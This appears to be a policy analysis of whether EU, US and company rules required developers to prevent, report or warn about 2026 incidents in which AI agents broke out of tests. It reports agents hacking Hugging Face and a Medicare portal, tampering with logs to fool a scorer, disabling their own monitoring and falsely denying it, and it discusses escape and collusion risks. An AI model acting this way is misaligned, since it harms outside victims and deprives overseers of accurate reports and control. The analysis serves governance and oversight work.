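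On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Meta disclosed a similar case within weeks.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

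By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

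Nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. Nearly everything public about them comes from voluntary disclosure, so a developer with no published cases may have safer agents, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures.

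### The EU's research exemption

The Hugging Face breach is the best documented of these incidents, so it is a good test of the rules. The relevant duties are to prevent such a breach, to report it to an authority and to warn the victim.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). If they are right, the Act imposed none of the three duties on OpenAI.

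The European Commission may take a narrower view of the exemption. People familiar with its plans say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed what its models might do, without having to regulate the test itself.

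That argument works better for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model. A developer has duties for a model it sells, and these do not obviously lapse whenever it runs another test. But according to METR's (2026) guide to the legislation, the systemic-risk rules concern models that a company deploys or will deploy in the EU. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model, so the Act is less likely to cover that model than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the research model did most of the damage.

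The Commission might argue that using a model inside a company also counts as putting it into service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it is unsure how the article applies to general-purpose models. This reading would support the Commission's argument if OpenAI's staff had been using the research model to write the company's software. It supports the argument less here, because running a model on ExploitGym to measure its abilities is testing in the ordinary sense.

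The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which in the Act means planned trials outside the laboratory. Such trials have their own safeguards, but OpenAI had not planned one. The wording suggests that a company has more duties when it tests a model in public on purpose than when the model gets out by accident, which would be strange.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. It sets duties on loss of control and a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. GPT-5.6 agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset, so OpenAI may have had to file a report on that model by 25 July. However, the code cannot extend the Act to activity that the Act exempts. It also does not require a developer to warn the organisation its agent has attacked.

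### What counts as a reportable incident in the United States

California's SB 53 covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that when developers report a critical safety incident, they must state whether it involved internal use.

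The difficulty is how "critical safety incident" is defined. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind, deception by the model, could apply. Deception counts only if it helps the model get around its developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

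When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August findings make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents' work included "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, which OpenAI could argue is different from deceiving OpenAI.

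Arnold and Llerena think the law's exception for testing arguably does not apply to OpenAI's evaluation because, although OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, nothing suggests that it wanted the agents to deceive their developer or attack a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exception is narrower than that.

They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to show. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements, and this breach was far from causing mass injury. But OpenAI has since weakened its best defence by calling the incident a "warning shot" that shows it is possible to lose control of today's models.

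The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger in late August than in July, but the deadline, 15 days after discovery, would have passed on 4 August. A developer has to decide whether an incident is reportable while it still knows little about the incident, and the state cannot easily check that decision without the facts a report would contain. Even then, the state would have learned little from a report, since the law requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

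In the October case, an agent weakened OpenAI's monitoring and denied having done so, which looks more clearly like deception of the developer. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation for it, so the increase in risk would again be open to dispute.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same definition, so New York's shorter deadline will not affect incidents that fall outside that definition. None of the three laws' incident-reporting rules would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

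### Whether OpenAI's own framework applied

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may go further than the law, because its safeguards for models at the High threshold in cybersecurity also cover large-scale internal use. But it leaves unclear whether a few thousand agents working on a test would count as large-scale.

A dispute in February shows how much depends on how OpenAI interprets its own framework. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, and that this model could not. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests (Fortune, 2026).

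In July, the agents kept up a coordinated attack for days, which is better evidence of long-range autonomy than an indirect test. OpenAI promised to review the incident under its framework. If it found that the framework had required more protection, California could in principle penalise the company for breaking its own commitment. This is probably the most direct way SB 53 could have required OpenAI to prevent the breach, and it depends on wording that OpenAI chose.

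Since July, OpenAI has made its internal rules much stricter. It now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to justify letting the test run. The rule reaches the fourth level of coverage within OpenAI because it assigns someone to respond. But OpenAI can relax it at any time, and a review by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cited by KQED, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at certain danger points.

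### Hacking without a hacker

A person who did what these agents did could go to prison. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were involved, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

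The law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. The agents cannot be defendants. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made the same point about knowledge in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

This defence weakens with repetition. In May, OpenAI could say that nobody expected agents to look for internet access. After a year of published incidents, a developer that ran the same test with the same precautions would find it harder to claim surprise. Still, carelessness without intent is more naturally a matter for civil courts. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. A court might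 eventually decide how carefully a company must contain its tests, but only after a test has caused harm.

Anti-hacking law also does not require the company responsible for an accidental break-in to disclose it. Data-breach laws in places such as California require the company that lost the data to notify the people affected. Hugging Face might have had to inform its users, but OpenAI had no equivalent duty to inform Hugging Face.

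| Rules | Did OpenAI have to prevent the breach? | Did it have to report it? | Did it have to warn Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed, and least likely for the unreleased model | Disputed; within five days if the code applied | No |
| SB 53 | Only as far as its own framework required | Unclear; within 15 days if the definition applied | No |
| RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | No; from 2027, within 72 hours under the same definition | No |
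| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Possibly, depending on how OpenAI classified the models and the test | No | No |
| Computer-crime law | No, it forbids only deliberate break-ins | No | No |

The reporting deadlines are also weak because they run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its tests badly gets more time to report. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it began, so even a 72-hour deadline would have allowed the company to wait until 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the breach.

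### The Commission's investigations

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests cover security, including whether models can break out of the environments they run in, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring.

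Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August, after both incidents, so the companies may dispute the timing as well as the scope of the research exemption. An investigation could be useful even without a fine, because a clear ruling on Article 2(8) would show developers where the exemption ends. A ruling in the companies' favour would also show lawmakers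 what they need to change.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would require large AI companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. After such an incident, the department could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing.

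These incidents include a model hiding its actions from monitoring, interfering with an order to shut down, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. This definition fits the Hugging Face breach far better than California's does, because it does not require injuries or proof of catastrophic risk. But it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical breach would not appear to trigger the emergency powers, even though the bill's sponsors had cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill.

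The bill leaves some room for argument about whether its testing exception still applies when an agent breaks into another company's servers. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an agent that is breaking into those servers is no longer in one. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company would rely on that phrase because ExploitGym was structured. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exception as soon as an agent acts on a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

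The bill also would not cover a case like AISI's, because it applies only to companies that sell access to AI and earn at least $500 million a year from it. That excludes government institutes and most independent testers. For the companies it does cover, a shutdown order could have helped in July, but only if someone had known whose agents to stop.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

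Shared alerts could help in a situation like that of 16 to 20 July, when Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical details to every large developer at once, OpenAI might have recognised its own systems sooner. When the two companies compared information on 20 July, they found within a day the same stolen credentials and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

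The Paris Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Its signatories promise to share alerts, but these might not reach a small company or a foreign health service that had never heard of the agreement.

### Should tests be exempt?

Developers have good reasons to want some freedom in testing. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off shows what it could do if a criminal removed them, which developers need to know before release. AISI runs such tests for the same reason. Most misbehaviour in these tests is what the testers are looking for. If every successful attack on a practice target counted as an incident, companies would overwhelm regulators with reports about tests that had worked as intended.

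Strict rules might make testing worse. A company that risks an investigation whenever a test reveals something alarming has a reason to run fewer and easier tests. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this danger but point out that it arises when the law leaves companies free to decide how much to test. If the law set a minimum standard for testing, a company could not skip the required tests to avoid alarming results.

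OpenAI can also argue that its July tests are weak evidence of how its products behave. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is encouraging for customers but of little use to Hugging Face, because the version that attacked it lacked those protections.

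Testers can accept all of these arguments and still monitor their tests. To measure how well a model can hack, they have to turn off the filters that stop it from hacking, but not the software that shows them what it is doing. OpenAI seems to agree, since it now requires such monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company has also asked the state to strengthen that law, SB 53. According to Goryachev, OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

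The arguments do not justify an exemption for harm to outsiders either. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and could not prepare for it. An exemption that covered the laboratory but ended when an agent first contacted someone else's computer would protect nearly all useful testing. It would also be easier to apply than California's definition, because it is usually easier to determine whether an agent entered another company's system than whether it meant to deceive.

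This rule would be hard to apply in a case like AISI's. Its agents had permission to use the internet, so they were in contact with other people's computers from the start, and some of that contact, such as downloading a tool from a public site, is harmless. A rule would have to distinguish ordinary use of a public service from attempts to deceive its users or gain unauthorised access. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding finer controls on what agents can reach and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

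### The cases that remain uncovered

Current rules do not clearly require anyone to contain and monitor tests of a model that its developer will never release, even when that model is the company's most capable. They do call for large developers to consider the risks of internal use, and the EU's code may require a quick report on a model that is already on sale.

Another gap is that no law required OpenAI's staff to report the early warnings they saw in May and June, because no outsider had yet been harmed. Stopping the tests in those weeks would have prevented the breach. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers should report unexpected behaviour and security failures before harm occurs, with longer deadlines for less urgent cases. Governments would learn more from these reports than from reports of disasters, which they would hear about anyway.

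| Uncovered case | Closest document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model that its developer will never release attacks an outsider during a test | SB 53, through its rules on internal use | A duty to contain, monitor and stop tests that does not depend on the developer's own framework |
| A break-in causes no injury and the agent's deception is debatable | EU Code of Practice, with its five-day report on cybersecurity breaches | A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems, whether or not the model is on the market |
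| Agents show clear warning signs in a test but have not yet harmed an outsider | OpenAI's internal rule on pausing after serious alerts | A binding version for all large developers, and someone outside the company who hears about the warning |
| The victim does not know whose agent attacked it | The Paris Call, with its shared alerts | A duty to warn the victim directly, with a deadline |
| A government institute or independent tester runs the agent | AISI's own guidelines on isolating tests | Binding rules for testers that did not develop the model |

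The Medicare breach shows why a report to a regulator cannot replace a warning to the victim. A report under SB 53 would go to California, and a report under the EU code would go to Brussels. Neither rule would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government that an agent had been inside its health portal.

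## Why these cases stayed uncovered

Several things could explain the gaps. Guidance may stop at the boundary of one organisation, developers may test only one model at a time, or the risks may be too hard to measure. Standards may take too long, there may be no one with authority on the open internet, or the rule-makers may have left some cases out deliberately. These explanations overlap but have different implications. If slowness is the main cause, the gaps should close as agencies finish their work, but waiting will not help if no one has the authority to act.

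### Guidance for one organisation at a time

Most guidance on AI agents tells organisations how to govern their own agents. The guidance is voluntary, so the agencies that issue it naturally address whoever can follow it. But it doesn't cover cases where an agent rents a server from a stranger, spreads its money over 12 cloud companies or removes another customer from a gym's waiting list. In each case, one party can see the problem but a different party can fix it.

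Recent American work mostly follows this pattern. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "AI".) NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It says future work should clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. That list omits hosting and payment companies, although only the host can quickly switch off a copy of an agent running on its server.

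In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate agents. The practices are mainly for the organisations that run the agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this focus leaves victims dangerously exposed.

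That criticism is only partly fair. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, and the agencies want each organisation to open a channel for reports from outsiders. These measures are closer to a duty to warn the victim than anything in the Paris Call. Still, a reporting channel would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the company did not know whose agents had attacked it.

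Some guidance does cross organisational boundaries. In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety. Their report on agents, published in July, gives separate advice to model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms. For example, it recommends that whoever controls the environment an agent runs in should be able to undo what the agent has done as well as stop it.

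Other gaps need only one organisation to fix them. A deployer could list its agent's accounts, and the makers of OpenClaw could move its log to a permanent folder.

### Tests of one model at a time

Developers' safety frameworks and the laws built around them rely on finding a model's dangerous abilities before release. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways those abilities can grow afterwards without any change to the model:

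- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing power on each task. With one such technique, a Qwen model with only four billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from better software around the model, such as new tools or a team of sub-agents.
- **Asset gain** comes from resources the developer never had, such as a government's classified data.

Systems gains are a particular problem for open-weight models. A developer may correctly judge before release that a model cannot replicate on its own. If someone later publishes software that makes replication possible, the developer cannot recall the model, and anyone can copy the software. Goemans and colleagues point out that building such software costs little compared with training a model.

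Testing models one at a time also does not show how they behave in groups. Watching one agent work alone would not have revealed how the agents in the Hugging Face incident would communicate.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model may still be the main limit on what an agent can do. They accept that testing models remains useful but want to add other forms of governance. Many developers now ask what someone could get a model to do with a given budget and amount of time, which is easier to answer than what the model could ever do.

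This explanation accounts well for why guidance omits collusion and abilities that only a group of agents has, but not for why it omits what happens after an agent escapes. A developer could know precisely how well its model copies itself and still have no duty to warn the company hosting an escaped copy.

### Risks that are hard to measure

A rule against releasing models that are likely to escape would need a test of how likely escape is. Reid and colleagues explain that such a test is difficult because testers can't rule out an ability just because it never appeared in their tests, however many they ran. Seeing the ability once would prove that the agent has it, but an agent with a reason to hide it is especially hard to clear.

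Simple statistics show how little a clean result proves. If an agent makes no escape attempt in n independent tests, the highest true rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even if the agent never tries to escape in 300 tests, it might still try in 1% of tasks. If customers gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it could make up to 1,000 attempts a day. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

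Test results can also become outdated as conditions change. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that books restaurant tables or other reservations. It passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents, but six months later it is competing with dozens for scarce slots. The old result no longer describes how it will behave, partly because agents like it have changed the marketplace.

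Official methods for testing AI are still developing. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much AI improves what a person can do. Developers have tested for uplift for years. If official methods for measuring it are still in draft, a reliable measure of an agent's tendency to accumulate resources is probably further away.

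Poor measurement helps explain two gaps. OpenAI has no threshold for replication, and it considered its threat models immature. There is also no rule that specifies when similar prices amount to collusion between agents.

But many useful rules need no estimate of risk. NIST, NSA and CISA leave a scoring system for incident severity to future work, but they already recommend restricting agents to approved network connections and building ways to shut them down quickly. A company only needs to know about a break-in to be required to warn the victim. Participants in the Singapore meeting concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies needed stronger incentives to use them.

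### NIST's agent programme and the pace of new models

Standards bodies consult widely before they publish, and developers release new models in the meantime, as they did during NIST's work in 2026.

In January, NIST asked for information on how to secure agents. The questions covered threats, human supervision, monitoring and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed on 17 February. *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST promised guidance and other results "in the coming months".

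| 2026 | NIST's work on AI and agents | New models |
|---|---|---|
| January | Request for information on securing agents | |
| February | Agent standards initiative and a concept paper on agent identity | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March | Comments on securing agents close | GPT-5.4 |
| April | Comments on identity close; listening sessions planned on barriers to adopting AI | |
| May | Workshop on managing incidents | |
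| July | Evaluation platform | GPT-5.6 |
| September | | GPT-6 Astra |
| October | Ten practices for incidents, with NSA and CISA; second blog post on agent identity | |
| November | Workshop report; drafts on attacks against agents and on measuring uplift | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

About nine months passed between the request for information and the ten practices. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks models could complete grew nearly sixfold in that period. NIST (2026) released the draft on attacks against agents on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day the draft came out (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

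None of NIST's publications in the table is a finished technical standard or a binding rule. Digital Policy Alert's database of government policies lists the AI Agent Standards Initiative as "under deliberation" (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Pillsbury notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers. That influence would take still longer to reach the companies that run agents.

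Some gaps exist because guidance is slow to catch up with new practices. For example, agents started writing large numbers of their own tools only recently, so it is unsurprising that nobody has set rules for labelling or checking those tools.

However, governments can move quickly. The ten practices appeared about twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the practices particularly concern models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, like those in the breach. Singapore revised its framework for agents within four months. Speed alone was not enough, because these quickly produced documents left most of the same cases uncovered.

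NIST's choice of subjects matters as much as its pace. The November draft on agents classifies attacks against them, so finishing it sooner would not help with an agent that misbehaves when no one is attacking it. The initiative's priorities also do not specifically include collusion or agents that accumulate resources.

### Nobody in charge on the open internet

Reid and colleagues argue that some problems need cooperation that no single company can arrange. Identity is the clearest example, because no widely trusted organisation issues verifiable identities to agents.

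Websites once had a similar problem. To offer a secure connection, a site needs a certificate that browsers trust. These certificates became almost universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Reid and colleagues find that nobody has the funding and standing to do the same for agents. They suggest that a standards body could do this with government money, but none has.

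The comparison is partly encouraging because the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt had no power to make anyone use it. But its certificates show only that the applicant controls a web address. An agent's identity would have to show who is responsible for the agent, which is harder to check and would reveal more about the owner.

Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might rely on it. Current decentralised systems instead use identities that expire quickly. If each lasted an hour, an agent running for 30 days would need 720 of them. It would lose its identity whenever it could not get a new one.

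NIST's work on identity may eventually help. Its second blog post on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in October. But according to Pillsbury, the original concept paper concerned agents in "enterprise environments", where a company can already decide which identities to accept.

Stopping a failure that spreads across platforms is another open problem. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who adds hidden instructions to the replies of a tool that many companies' agents use, such as one that supplies market data. Some agents follow the instructions, while others include them in summaries that they send to agents elsewhere. Within hours, the instructions reach dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another.

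The operator of the tool registry can remove the tool, but not the instructions that have already spread. Stopping those might require marketplaces, identity services and hosts to act together. Stock exchanges already halt trading in a crisis, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to cyberattacks, but nobody has brought the operators of agent platforms together to agree on a similar procedure. An operator that halted its service might also face claims from customers who lost business, and Reid and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would protect the operator.

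Detecting dangerous groups of agents is harder still, because no one can observe the whole population. Organisations could volunteer to share data, but partial coverage misses most groups. If the volunteers ran 30% of all agents, and colluding agents were spread evenly across the population, the volunteers would see both members of a colluding pair 9% of the time and all members of a group of five about 0.2% of the time. At best, they might notice some groups from a few of their members.

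A government can still regulate companies in its own territory. According to the report from the Singapore meeting, China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and certifications. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its national emergency system to advanced AI, although the prevention and warning mechanisms were still under development.

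Nobody can order a shutdown across borders or monitor all agents at once because nobody has the authority to do so. But the United States and the EU have authority over their own hosting companies, so a lack of authority does not explain why they have not required those companies to respond to a credible warning about an escaped model.

### Cases that authors chose to leave out

Some omissions are explicit. The Singapore meeting's report on agents states that its controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It does not address agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning exactly as engineered". An agent that gradually gathers accounts with valid credentials, because its training made it seek resources, would fall outside the report. This kind of agent also passes the identity and software checks in the six cyber security agencies' guide.

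The participants call this a broader systemic risk, and their main report makes research on loss of control a priority, so they did not dismiss it as remote. Their method better explains why it stayed uncovered. They collected practices that developers already use and governments already recommend, so a risk with no existing practice was unlikely to appear. They also took their starting list of dangers partly from the six-agency guide and OWASP's Top 10, so gaps in those documents could carry over.

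The participants also leave the retirement of agents to future work, including how to cancel their credentials, stop their sub-agents and release their cloud resources. These steps are most of what someone would need to do about an agent whose owner had died. Reid and colleagues similarly leave out dealings between two people's personal agents.

By October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA had covered part of what the Singapore participants left out. They define a "control incident" as a significant action that breaks the limits set by the operator (whoever runs the agent) and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. They give unauthorised payments as an example, and advise organisations to watch for ways an agent could copy its model's weights. They also define near-misses, which would cover the kind of warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

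The definition of a control incident, however, depends on the limits the operator sets. If two shops' pricing agents collude to keep prices high, they are doing what their owners asked, so the collusion would not count.

Concern for industry probably influenced some decisions. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST's agent centre says it wants agents to be "widely adopted with confidence" and hopes to secure American dominance in the technology. Collins cites the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry group that urged policymakers to encourage industry-led standards and match rules to the risk in each setting. Neither source shows that the agency or the industry had a particular risk removed from a document.

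The evidence that a gap was deliberate is stronger where someone changed an existing rule or wrote an exception into it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stopped using replication as a trigger for safeguards. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and its lawmakers exempted research and testing before release. These decisions were deliberate, though there may have been good reasons for them.

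### The case for leaving gaps open

A rule written too early can rely on the wrong measure. The EU and California both use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models need the strictest oversight. That was reasonable when models became more capable mainly through more training. If Goemans and colleagues are right, the measure will become less useful as small models gain abilities from better software and more computing after release. Lawmakers who now set a precise limit on sub-agents or tool calls could make the same mistake.

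Rules can also encourage companies to do only what the rules require. Gunter Ollmann, a security executive quoted by SiliconANGLE, welcomes NIST's push for industry-led standards but warns that standards alone will not prevent abuse. He wants companies to keep testing how their agents behave under attack, which would reveal new problems that a fixed list of controls might miss.

Courts may be able to deal with some cases without new rules. If a company expects to pay for the harm its agents cause, it has a reason to prevent that harm in whatever way works best. In simplified form, preventing an incident is worth up to

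q × H

to the company, where H is the harm to the victim and q is the chance that the victim identifies the company and wins compensation. For a break-in that costs the victim $1 million, the company has a reason to spend up to $500,000 on prevention if victims succeed half the time. If they succeed one time in 50, that falls to $20,000.

Liability is therefore most useful when the victim knows whose agent caused the harm and the company can pay. Hugging Face eventually learned whose agent was responsible, but the victim of an ownerless agent might never find anyone to sue. Reid and colleagues point out that some harm results from many reasonable actions, with no single party clearly at fault. Insurance could spread the cost, but the Singapore participants say that methods for pricing agents' failures are still immature.

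These arguments are persuasive against detailed technical rules and fixed capability thresholds, but much weaker against a duty to warn victims or to keep a record of an agent's accounts, because those duties do not depend on how the technology develops. They would also help the courts, since a victim who has been warned is more likely to know whom to sue.

### Which explanations hold up

No single explanation fits every case. The most useful test is whether removing one obstacle would have been enough to close a particular gap.

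| Uncovered case | Most likely explanation | Evidence against a simpler one |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model's copy runs on a foreign server | Guidance stops at the developer's systems, and nobody can order a shutdown across borders | Better tests before release would not help the host find the copy |
| Pricing agents with different owners keep prices high | Developers test models separately, and tacit collusion is hard to measure | Competition authorities already exist, so a new authority would not be enough |
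| A group of agents has abilities that none of its members has | Developers test models separately, and nobody can observe every group | Developers could test teams of their own model now |
| An agent keeps running after its owner dies | Authors left the retirement of agents for later | Deployers could leave instructions without any new technology |
| Agents show warning signs in a test but have not harmed outsiders | Lawmakers tied reporting to harm or exempted testing | OpenAI's staff had already seen the signs |
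| A personal agent harms a bystander | Guidance is for organisations and their own users | The gym could notify the customer without measuring any risk |
| Agents use tools that other agents wrote | The practice grew faster than guidance | Existing lists of approved tools cover only part of the problem |

The focus on one organisation, separate testing of models, lack of authority and deliberate omission each explain two of the seven cases. Lack of authority will probably be the hardest to remedy, because many companies or several governments would have to cooperate. Separate testing is a strong explanation for the gap on collusion but a weak one for most other gaps. The difficulty of measuring a risk is a good reason not to set a threshold, but it does little to justify leaving out a required warning.

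The slow pace of writing standards is the least convincing general explanation for these gaps, because documents that appeared quickly had many of the same ones. Deliberate choice matters more than it first appears, especially for testing before release. Some gaps left by choice are also easier to close, since lawmakers can change an exemption they wrote without waiting for new science or an international authority.
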